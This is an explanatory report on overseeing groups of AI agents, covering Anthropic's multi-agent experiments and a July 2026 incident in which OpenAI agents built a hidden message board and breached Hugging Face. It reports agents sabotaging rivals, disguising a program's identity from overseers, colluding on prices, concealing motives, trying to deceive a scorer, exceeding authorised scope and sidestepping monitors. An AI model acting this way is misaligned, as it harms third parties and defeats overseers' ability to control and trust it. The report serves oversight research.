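The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol* is an open standard for agents that different companies build and run on separate servers. Agents can learn what others can do, agree on a format such as text or a form, and work together on long tasks "without exposing their internal state, memory, or tools". IBM's *What is A2A protocol (Agent2Agent)?* describes this as a privacy benefit, because a company can offer an agent's services without revealing its proprietary logic. The Linux Foundation has hosted the protocol since June 2025, and it reached version 1.0 in 2026, according to Tyk's *A2A protocol*.

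Suppose a university plans a lecture with three agents: a coordinator that runs on Claude, a hall agent that belongs to a venue company, and a speaker agent that runs an open-weight model on the university's own computers. The university can save very different records for each agent.

| Agent | What the university can save | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator on Claude | Instructions, messages, use of tools, summaries of reasoning | The raw trace, except as an encrypted copy |
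| Hall agent through A2A | Requests, replies and progress updates | The trace, instructions, memory and tools |
| Speaker agent on an open-weight model | Everything, including traces and activations | Nothing |

If the hall agent wrongly replies that the hall is free on the 17th, the university can tell from its log which agent made the false statement, but not whether that agent misread the calendar, used an old copy or never looked. The university also can't edit the calendar and rerun the agent, as a developer could with a tool like AGDebugger. Only the venue company might have records that explain the error.

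The university could still build one readable record of what passed between the agents. It could number and timestamp every request, and require each reply to state the evidence, when the agent checked it and what remains uncertain. Its contracts could also require each company to keep its agents' traces and release them after a failure. Without such a clause, the record would contain only rationales and results. The university could check "the calendar showed the 17th free at 10:40" against the calendar, but it would have to trust a statement such as "I considered all the dates".

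### Anthropic's experiments with groups of Claude agents

Developers can watch their own models more closely than customers can. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) reports experiments in which researchers gave groups of Claude agents a shared task or conflicting ones.

In one experiment, 45 agents with a shared forum looked for security flaws in 15 open-source projects. Using Claude Mythos Preview, they found 266 flaws with 27 million tokens, while agents working independently found 21 with 6.5 million. About half of the group's flaws were outside the directories that the researchers had assigned to the independent agents. Within those directories, Anthropic considers the two methods comparable per token. The group could both communicate and choose where to search, and the experiment can't separate the effects of the two. Only 12 flaws turned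 up in both searches, which is a good reason to use both methods.

Building something together was harder. For 12 hours, groups of 10 to 80 agents worked on a text-based fantasy game with a forum and a shared code repository. Telling the agents which teams to form, or naming one of them chief executive, made little difference, and all the games were bad. To measure coordination, the researchers counted how many proposed changes the agents merged into the main program. They also measured how much each agent worked on files that others had written. If an agent wrote 90% of one file and 20% of another, its sharing score is

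(0.9 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.8) / (0.9 + 0.2) = 0.23.

Groups of 80 agents running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes, respectively, but merged few of them. The groups running Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only the Sonnet 5 group had both a high merge rate and substantial sharing among agents. An overseer who saw only the merge rate would have mistaken the agents' avoidance of each other for good coordination.

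Copies of one model also tend to make the same choice at the same time. In an early version of the game experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave their branch of the code the same name. When agents had to share a job queue with no other way to coordinate, they flooded it with automatic requests. One run had 2.4 million requests and only 117 accepted jobs. Each request could look sensible in a single agent's trace, and the problem appears only in the total.

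In a pricing game, three to eight agents each tried to maximise their own profit. Those with a private channel had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Agents without a direct channel matched prices to the penny by reading a public list. Anthropic calls this collusion too. Equal prices alone don't prove collusion, because sellers who undercut each other down to the wholesale price would also end up charging the same amount. With no messages to read, an overseer would have to compare prices with costs to tell the difference.

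Anthropic also ran hidden-profile tasks in which four agents chose between two options. Groups running Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time. Groups of other models did so 17% to 36% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance, although single agents with all the facts scored close to 100%. A much stronger model reduces the failure that Li and colleagues found with HiddenBench but doesn't remove it.

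In the most hostile experiment, three copies of a model had to rewrite the same program on one server, each in a different language, and none knew about the others at first. Agents from every model tested sabotaged their rivals. They disabled accounts and wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down competing programs. One Opus 4.6 agent planned to have its Rust program identify itself as TypeScript so that a rival's script would not shut it down, and an overseer who checked only the server's status page would have seen a healthy TypeScript program.

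Mythos 5 agents reached a truce in 98% of 120 runs, sometimes after one had locked the others out. In several runs they agreed to a performance contest between their programming languages, and the losers gave up their users' instructions. The agent working in Rust proposed metrics that sounded neutral but would probably favour Rust, and its private trace included a warning to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The other agents saw only the proposal, which concealed the motive shown in the trace. A customer running the same model could get at most a summary of the trace, which might leave the warning out.

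Anthropic chose which passages to quote, and doesn't report how often traces revealed a hidden plan or whether a monitor would have caught one. The quotations therefore show that traces can reveal hidden plans, but not how reliably they do so. The failures are also hard to extrapolate to mixed groups, because all the agents were Claude models and many had identical prompts. Anthropic expects agents with different backgrounds to vary more in their behavior.

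### Ten thousand agents on one problem

The largest run that a developer has described in such detail took place in September 2026. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that agents running an unreleased model proved that the standard equations of fluid motion can break down, because a fluid that starts at rest under a smooth force can reach unlimited speed in a finite time. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars".

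OpenAI divided the agents into groups and gave them different versions of the problem. Some tried to prove that a fluid's motion always stays smooth, and others tried to prove that it can break down. Agents could message only members of their own group. After nearly 100 agents solved a related problem without viscosity in about 50 hours, OpenAI moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and included that solution in their prompts. Later, it used Codex, its programming agent, to collect the most useful insights from each group and pass them to the others in new prompts. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents working at once and received insights from other groups in this way.

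The agents reached the solution after about 88 hours. They sent 2.7 million messages, an average of more than eight a second, and produced roughly 130 billion output tokens, or about 48,000 per message. At ten seconds per message, one person would need 7,500 hours to read the messages. Reading all the output at 250 words a minute would take about 6.5 million hours, or more than 3,000 working years. OpenAI says it monitored the run but doesn't describe what the monitors read or flagged.

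The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* lists what the company released: a write-up, a paper, and a version of the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI's account doesn't mention releasing the agents' messages or traces. People can trust the theorem without them, because the Lean check doesn't depend on how the agents found the proof. But to learn how the idea developed, a historian or an overseer would need the messages, the traces and the summaries that Codex passed between groups. Even with a full log of the winning group, a reader might credit Codex's summary with an idea that came from an agent in another group.

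OpenAI also doesn't describe a comparison with 10,000 agents that couldn't communicate. Its account shows that a group of this size can solve a famous problem, but controlled tests such as those of Park and colleagues are better evidence of what communication adds.

A dispute over credit showed another limit of voluntary disclosure. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who is an Anthropic employee, had been working on related problems and had put their drafts into Codex. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) quotes Buckmaster's account of asking OpenAI when it had sent its first prompt and whether the model had trained on those Codex sessions. OpenAI took some time to answer the first question directly, and Buckmaster says he got no answer about training.

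OpenAI later wrote that the effort began on September 1 after it heard rumours of a breakthrough, and that it had offered to show the two mathematicians all of its prompts. It denies that its researchers or agents saw the mathematicians' work before publication, but says it can't rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. Full transcripts could show whether an agent had opened a particular document during the run, but probably not whether earlier training had made an idea easier to find.

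Outsiders have sometimes had much better access. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the unsanctioned message board of July 2026 using more than 70,000 messages and files, as well as transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning.

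## The July 2026 case of 1,200 agents on a shared message board

In July 2026, OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents tasks from ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit known flaws in software. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and between July 8 and 13 they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and the agents gained access to some of its production systems and private data.

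OpenAI published a technical report on the incident on August 26. On the same day, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, described what they learned from the agents' messages and reasoning traces. They work for METR and Redwood Research and took no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI could remove non-public information from their text.

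Nobody designed this exchange or told the agents to cooperate. The case therefore provides evidence about how agents pool knowledge when they invent the method themselves, and about what their overseers notice.

### A request from a stuck agent

About 95% of the agents that took part in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest apparently ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities.

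Many of the tasks were probably impossible. No model has ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), and OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among these. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that a model had solved.

The agents could install software from an internal store called Artifactory, where they could see signs of each other's activity. Late on July 8, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible realised that it could leave text there for others. It posted this request:

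`zzHELP_PHASEONE_ARV010841_NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA`

The agents wrote their messages as folder names, which explains the compressed style. "PHASEONE" and "ARV010841" identify the program and the flaw. "NO_CONSUMER" means that the program never uses the output affected by the flaw, so the agent couldn't see how to exploit it. The letters "zz" kept the message at the top of a list in reverse alphabetical order.

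Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. Wijk and colleagues found many messages hard to understand in isolation, but other agents often understood them at once. The researchers suggest that the agents shared context because they were copies of the same or similar models working on similar tasks.

The founder took the name PHASEONE10841. Its trace shows that it thought many agents had discovered messaging at the same time, although its own messages had probably prompted some of them. An overseer who relied on that trace would have misjudged how the board began. Agents had also started a smaller board elsewhere in the store about five hours earlier, without the founder's knowledge.

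### How the agents pooled partial findings

Wijk and colleagues sorted the messages mainly by their opening words, so these figures are approximate.

| Kind of message | Number, July 7 to 13 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Information and ideas, including answers | 37,386 | 53% |
| Questions and requests | 19,261 | 27% |
| Results | 6,716 | 10% |
| Coordination, such as assignments and holds | 3,810 | 5% |
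| Automated logs | 3,115 | 4% |

The agents also shared at least 5,161 files, which they split into nearly a million pieces to fit the length limit.

More than a quarter of the messages were questions or requests, whereas Li and colleagues found that agents in hidden-profile tasks rarely asked what others knew. The agents on the board had better reasons to ask: they were stuck, they could see that others had different tasks, and some had days to work. In one exchange, an agent asked another for a method it believed the other had found. The second agent replied that it was working on different software, but offered to review the first agent's work if sent the details.

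Agents also passed on work before their time ran out. About ten hours after the board began, a new agent arrived with the founder's task and a much larger budget. The founder sent it a file of findings and unfinished projects. According to its trace, the new agent decided not to inspect some source code because the founder had already done so. This saved work, but any mistake in the founder's notes could pass to the new agent unchecked.

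The successor soon became a coordinator and sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. Some recipients passed parts of their work to others. Wijk and colleagues chose 30 agents at random and found that 9 had received an assignment that traced back to this coordinator. Because the sample was small, the true share could be anywhere from about 15% to 49%.

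Some agents risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to get information for the rest. The coordinator assigned recruiters, which looked for agents with little time left and sometimes pressed them hard to volunteer. One volunteer acknowledged in its trace that it would never see the result and described its choice as altruistic. These experiments made sense only in a group, because an agent working alone could not use a result that arrived after its run had ended.

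Wijk and colleagues think the group reached some milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone, but they had no comparison group to test this. The agents hadn't found a general way to fool the scorer by July 13, and the investigators couldn't tell how much of the coordination had helped and how much had been a distraction.

### Mailboxes, holds and signatures

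The board soon became too large to read. By the evening of July 9, a list of its top-level entries took up 14 megabytes, or about 3.5 million tokens at four characters a token. One agent created an inbox, a folder where others could leave it messages, but nobody used it. About five hours later, a second agent, apparently unaware of the first attempt, created its own inbox and told its peers how to use it. It then tried to leave a message in a colleague's inbox, which didn't exist yet. The colleague wrote to the second agent's inbox after another five hours, and the practice gradually spread. One later agent saw another's inbox and created its own within minutes, which eventually held 124 entries.

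With a mailbox, agents don't have to read everything, but the group is harder for an overseer to follow, who has to know which folders matter and which agents opened them.

Agents used words such as "owner", "HOLD" and "VETO" to avoid interfering with each other. In one team, a shared file disappeared and its owner, B, didn't respond. Another agent, D, had a copy but hesitated because only B was supposed to change the file. D looked at how a colleague had handled a similar case, announced a countdown, received no veto and restored the file. When B returned, it thanked D for taking over and added:

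`I_HOLD_writes_monitorTarget`

This meant B would keep watch but make no changes itself. The team had handled the absence sensibly, and the messages recorded who had acted and why.

In other cases the rules had little effect. One agent announced a riskier step and allowed only about 40 seconds for objections. Another found that its shared files had changed despite its hold, and couldn't tell whether whoever changed them was careless or hostile.

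One agent's veto sometimes restrained the group. An agent asked the board for consent to email a researcher and request access to a dataset. Another agent refused because it considered this social engineering, and the first agent dropped the idea. Both were taking part in a much larger breach at the time, so the objection to social engineering gave little assurance that they would avoid other misconduct.

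Anyone could post under any name. On July 13, an agent admitted that it had accidentally impersonated another agent and set off an action. Agents then began to sign important messages. To do this, an agent keeps one key secret and publishes a matching one. It uses the secret key to compute a signature from the message, and others use the public key to check the signature. By the end of the day, 19 agents had posted public keys and signed 429 messages.

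A signature shows that a message came from whoever holds the secret key, but it doesn't show that the holder is honest or correct. Readers also have to check the signature, and Wijk and colleagues found one agent that apparently acted on a signed message without checking it.

### A false premise about the scoring

Within hours of the board's creation, the agents worked out how to produce the expected answer to any task without solving it. Submitting this answer would have earned full marks, because OpenAI's version of the test did not check how agents obtained their answers. But the agents had read the published paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also read their transcripts and reject an answer obtained the wrong way.

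Simon (2026), in *The Crowd in the Machine*, calls this a shared belief, meaning a statement that agents made and used to guide their actions, whatever their inner experience may be. The founder passed it on when it told its successor that the known answer was useless because the scorer was "STRICT_CAUSAL". Agents that had seen the answer called themselves "poisoned", and some repeated the premise by warning newcomers not to look at it.

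Much of the group's work followed from this mistake. Wijk and colleagues think that efforts to get past the imagined check made up most of the board's activity from the evening of July 9 until the attack on Hugging Face. The attack grew out of the same work. The investigators had AI analysts examine the traces of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The analysts tagged 97 as wanting access to the scorer or information about it, and also tagged 89 as wanting solutions or records of other runs. The investigators didn't have time to check the tags in detail.

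Simon argues that the agents' agreement grew while their evidence did not, because the belief came from one document and from each other. Suppose that an observation is twice as likely if a claim is true as it is if the claim is false. Ten independent observations multiply the odds that the claim is true by

2¹⁰ = 1,024.

If ten agents repeat what they read in one document, and the document is worth one such observation, the odds only double. A log would still show ten confirmations, just as it would if each agent had made its own observation. The agents in this case had no private evidence about whether the scorer read transcripts, unlike agents in an information cascade, whose choices stop revealing the private evidence they have.

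Agents on the board could correct errors that they were able to test. When some agents' containers, the isolated environments they ran in, unexpectedly reset, an early theory was that memory errors were the cause. That theory lost support after other agents reported resets without heavy memory use. An agent then predicted the time of the next wave of resets from very little data, and others rejected its theory when the prediction failed. But a later forecast still led some agents to hurry their plans for a wave that didn't arrive on time.

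The premise about the scorer was much harder to test. An agent's run ended when it submitted an answer, so an agent that submitted the known answer and passed would have been unable to tell the others. Some agents arranged for information to reach the board after they had finished. This revealed part of the command that started the scorer, but not whether the scorer read transcripts.

Signatures couldn't correct the premise either, because every signer could sincerely repeat it. Simon suggests that better authentication might even help a false belief spread by making its source look more reliable. An overseer who knew how OpenAI scored the test could have recognised the mistake from one clear message, but no such overseer was reading the board.

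### Warnings before the attack

OpenAI had several chances to notice what the agents were doing.

| Date in 2026 | What staff saw | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | A team observed an agent using an earlier message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Agents continued to use the board |
| June 27 | A security tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to ExploitGym agents using a message board | On-call staff advised that the test didn't have to stop |
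| July 5 | An alert followed an outage, and responders found that agents had gained administrator access to the store | OpenAI replaced the store, which erased the board, and resumed cybersecurity tests on July 7 |
| July 19 | A security tool flagged unusual activity | OpenAI began stopping the tests and connected its agents to the Hugging Face attack the next day |

Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the break-in on July 16, before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible.

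OpenAI says the leaders in charge of detection and response weren't aware of the board, or of the significance of the agents' communication, when they dealt with the July 5 alert. Responders had identified the board eight days earlier, but that information hadn't reached the people who needed it, much like an unshared fact in a hidden profile. OpenAI now accepts that some of the early signals could have triggered a faster response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* makes the stronger charge that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. The article draws on OpenAI's report, so it isn't independent evidence of what staff knew.

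The alerts came from tools that watch networks and accounts, which can show that an agent is contacting something unusual but not that hundreds of agents are dividing up a project. The traces contained much clearer evidence of that. OpenAI already had a program for monitoring traces, but it focused on agents that write code inside the company rather than on research tests like this one.

### Traces that stated the agents' intentions

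When investigators finally read the traces, they often found plain statements of intent. One agent taking part in the attack wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another recognised that the attack was outside the scope of its task but continued, reasoning "task impossible, peers doing it". OpenAI describes the traces as "highly explicit" about attempts to deceive the scorer.

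Agents sometimes raised ethical objections, but these rarely changed what they did. At least one refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person, but none of them did. Some treated the board as the authority to consult.

These findings support monitoring of traces, because a monitor could have read motives in plain language instead of decoding them or inferring them from actions alone. The findings don't show how often agents left a relevant motive out of their traces. The investigators found few signs of agents trying to avoid detection by people, but their searches could have missed such reasoning. The agents also seemed unconcerned that anyone might read their traces. Wijk and colleagues suggest this may be because OpenAI tries not to train on the traces. Models that expected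 their traces to be read might have written less openly.

### Six days with 1,300 transcripts

The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They began with about 80 transcripts, had about 285 by the end of the first visit, and received most of the final 1,300 on the third. Most transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens. If the average were two million tokens, the whole set would contain about 2.6 billion, and a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 130,000 hours to read it.

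The investigators gave most of the work to AI analysts running on GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 of free API credits from OpenAI. On the last visit, OpenAI let them process 400 million tokens a minute, enough in theory to read 2.6 billion tokens in under seven minutes. The analysts searched the full set 12 times for different kinds of behaviour, including attacks on Hugging Face, help for peers and attempts to deceive people. The figure of 700 attackers comes from one of these searches rather than a count by hand.

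The investigators could establish much more once they had a larger set of transcripts. When OpenAI sampled roughly 300 messages about the attack, it could trace only 25% of them to an agent among the first 285 transcripts. The investigators later sampled 100 messages of all kinds and, using the larger set, found the exact action that produced 93 of them and the likely author of six more. They could follow most projects from one agent to the next only after they had the larger set.

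Most actions had no recorded time, so the investigators estimated when they happened from moments when an agent had seen a clock. In about 139,000 tests of this method, half of the estimates were within about 12 seconds of the true time, but the worst was about nine hours off. Such errors matter when an overseer needs to know whether an agent acted before or after reading a message. Many transcripts also lacked small parts of an agent's activity, and about 7% contained small falsified records.

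The AI analysts wrote more than a thousand pages, and the investigators couldn't check most of their work. One analyst missed a large amount of data when it prepared an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Analysts often failed to highlight the most important findings.

They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. One agent had submitted a harmful change to a private Hugging Face project and described it as routine diagnostics. The analyst that summarised the case didn't clearly say that this was malicious and deceptive. A different analyst then suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, treating approval from other attackers on the board as a partial excuse. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models involved in the attack, and the investigators couldn't rule out that it had deliberately misled them,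 though they found no case of this.

People misread the messages too. The investigators first took "PHASEONE" to mean a stage of a project, and learned only on their last visit that it was an agent's name. Most of the words were ordinary English or technical abbreviations, but to understand them a reader needed to know the writer's task, the earlier messages and what other agents were doing. Even the published traces remain hard to interpret. OpenAI allowed the investigators to print only 30 excerpts verbatim. The investigators paraphrased others, and marked some parts of the paraphrases as uncertain because they didn't know what the agent had meant.

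### Communication during training and new monitoring

OpenAI searched the traces from one of the research model's training runs for communication that the agents weren't supposed to have. The overall rate of such communication stayed fairly constant during training, but the rate of more serious cases, such as agents sharing data they weren't meant to, rose sharply.

OpenAI thinks the habit grew out of training with an official tool for collaboration, where working with other agents is useful. In some training tasks without that tool, agents left notes in shared systems as a kind of memory or as a test. Others found the notes, inferred that they weren't alone and began to reply. OpenAI says training then reinforced this behaviour. The research model had also trained while an earlier version of the board existed, which may have made the idea easier to rediscover in July.

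This is evidence that training can strengthen communication nobody asked for. It doesn't show whether the agents' messages or traces became harder to read during training. The search could detect only communication that appeared in the traces or actions, and OpenAI measured a single run.

OpenAI is extending trace monitoring to training and testing, and aims to cover every case where a model can use tools. The monitors read reasoning, actions and sequences of activity. OpenAI wants them to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting a concern, and the most serious alerts will page someone at any hour. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. It is also developing a system to stop a test automatically if nobody answers.

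OpenAI says its current monitors would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, given how openly the agents wrote. But OpenAI tuned its searches after it knew what to look for, and it doesn't report how many false alarms the system raises. An alert also has to lead to action. On June 27, responders knew agents were using a message board, but the test continued. The new rule that staff should pause when they are unsure addresses that failure more directly than another alert would.

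The plan lists unauthorised coordination between agents as a behaviour that may require escalation, but OpenAI doesn't explain how its monitors will combine records from different agents. In July, many individual traces were explicit enough to justify an alarm. A group of agents would be harder to catch if each knew only a harmless part of the group's plan.

### How far the case generalises

The incident combined impossible tasks, very persistent models, long runs and reduced safeguards. In later tests, OpenAI found that the tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it used the instructions and software of its commercial products. The behaviour of these 1,200 agents therefore can't be used to estimate how ordinary customers' agents behave. The investigators also had data only on agents that had used the board, so they can't tell from it why tens of thousands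 of others didn't.

Simon compares the case with another OpenAI incident that began in May 2026. Agents doing timed web research made about 17,000 edits to a dormant German programming wiki, under more than 3,700 names they chose themselves, and shared answers there. They too invented naming conventions, but the sources don't document a hierarchy like the one on the July board. The similarity makes it less likely that July's communication was a freak event. But both groups of agents came from the same company and shared a development history, so the two incidents don't show that other developers' models would behave the same way.

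Outsiders would find it hard to test these explanations. OpenAI has deactivated and encrypted the research model, so nobody can currently rerun the tasks with and without a board. The company also hasn't released the full transcripts. Simon points out that researchers can already study the wiki edits, and proposes counting how often agents corrected a claim rather than repeating it.
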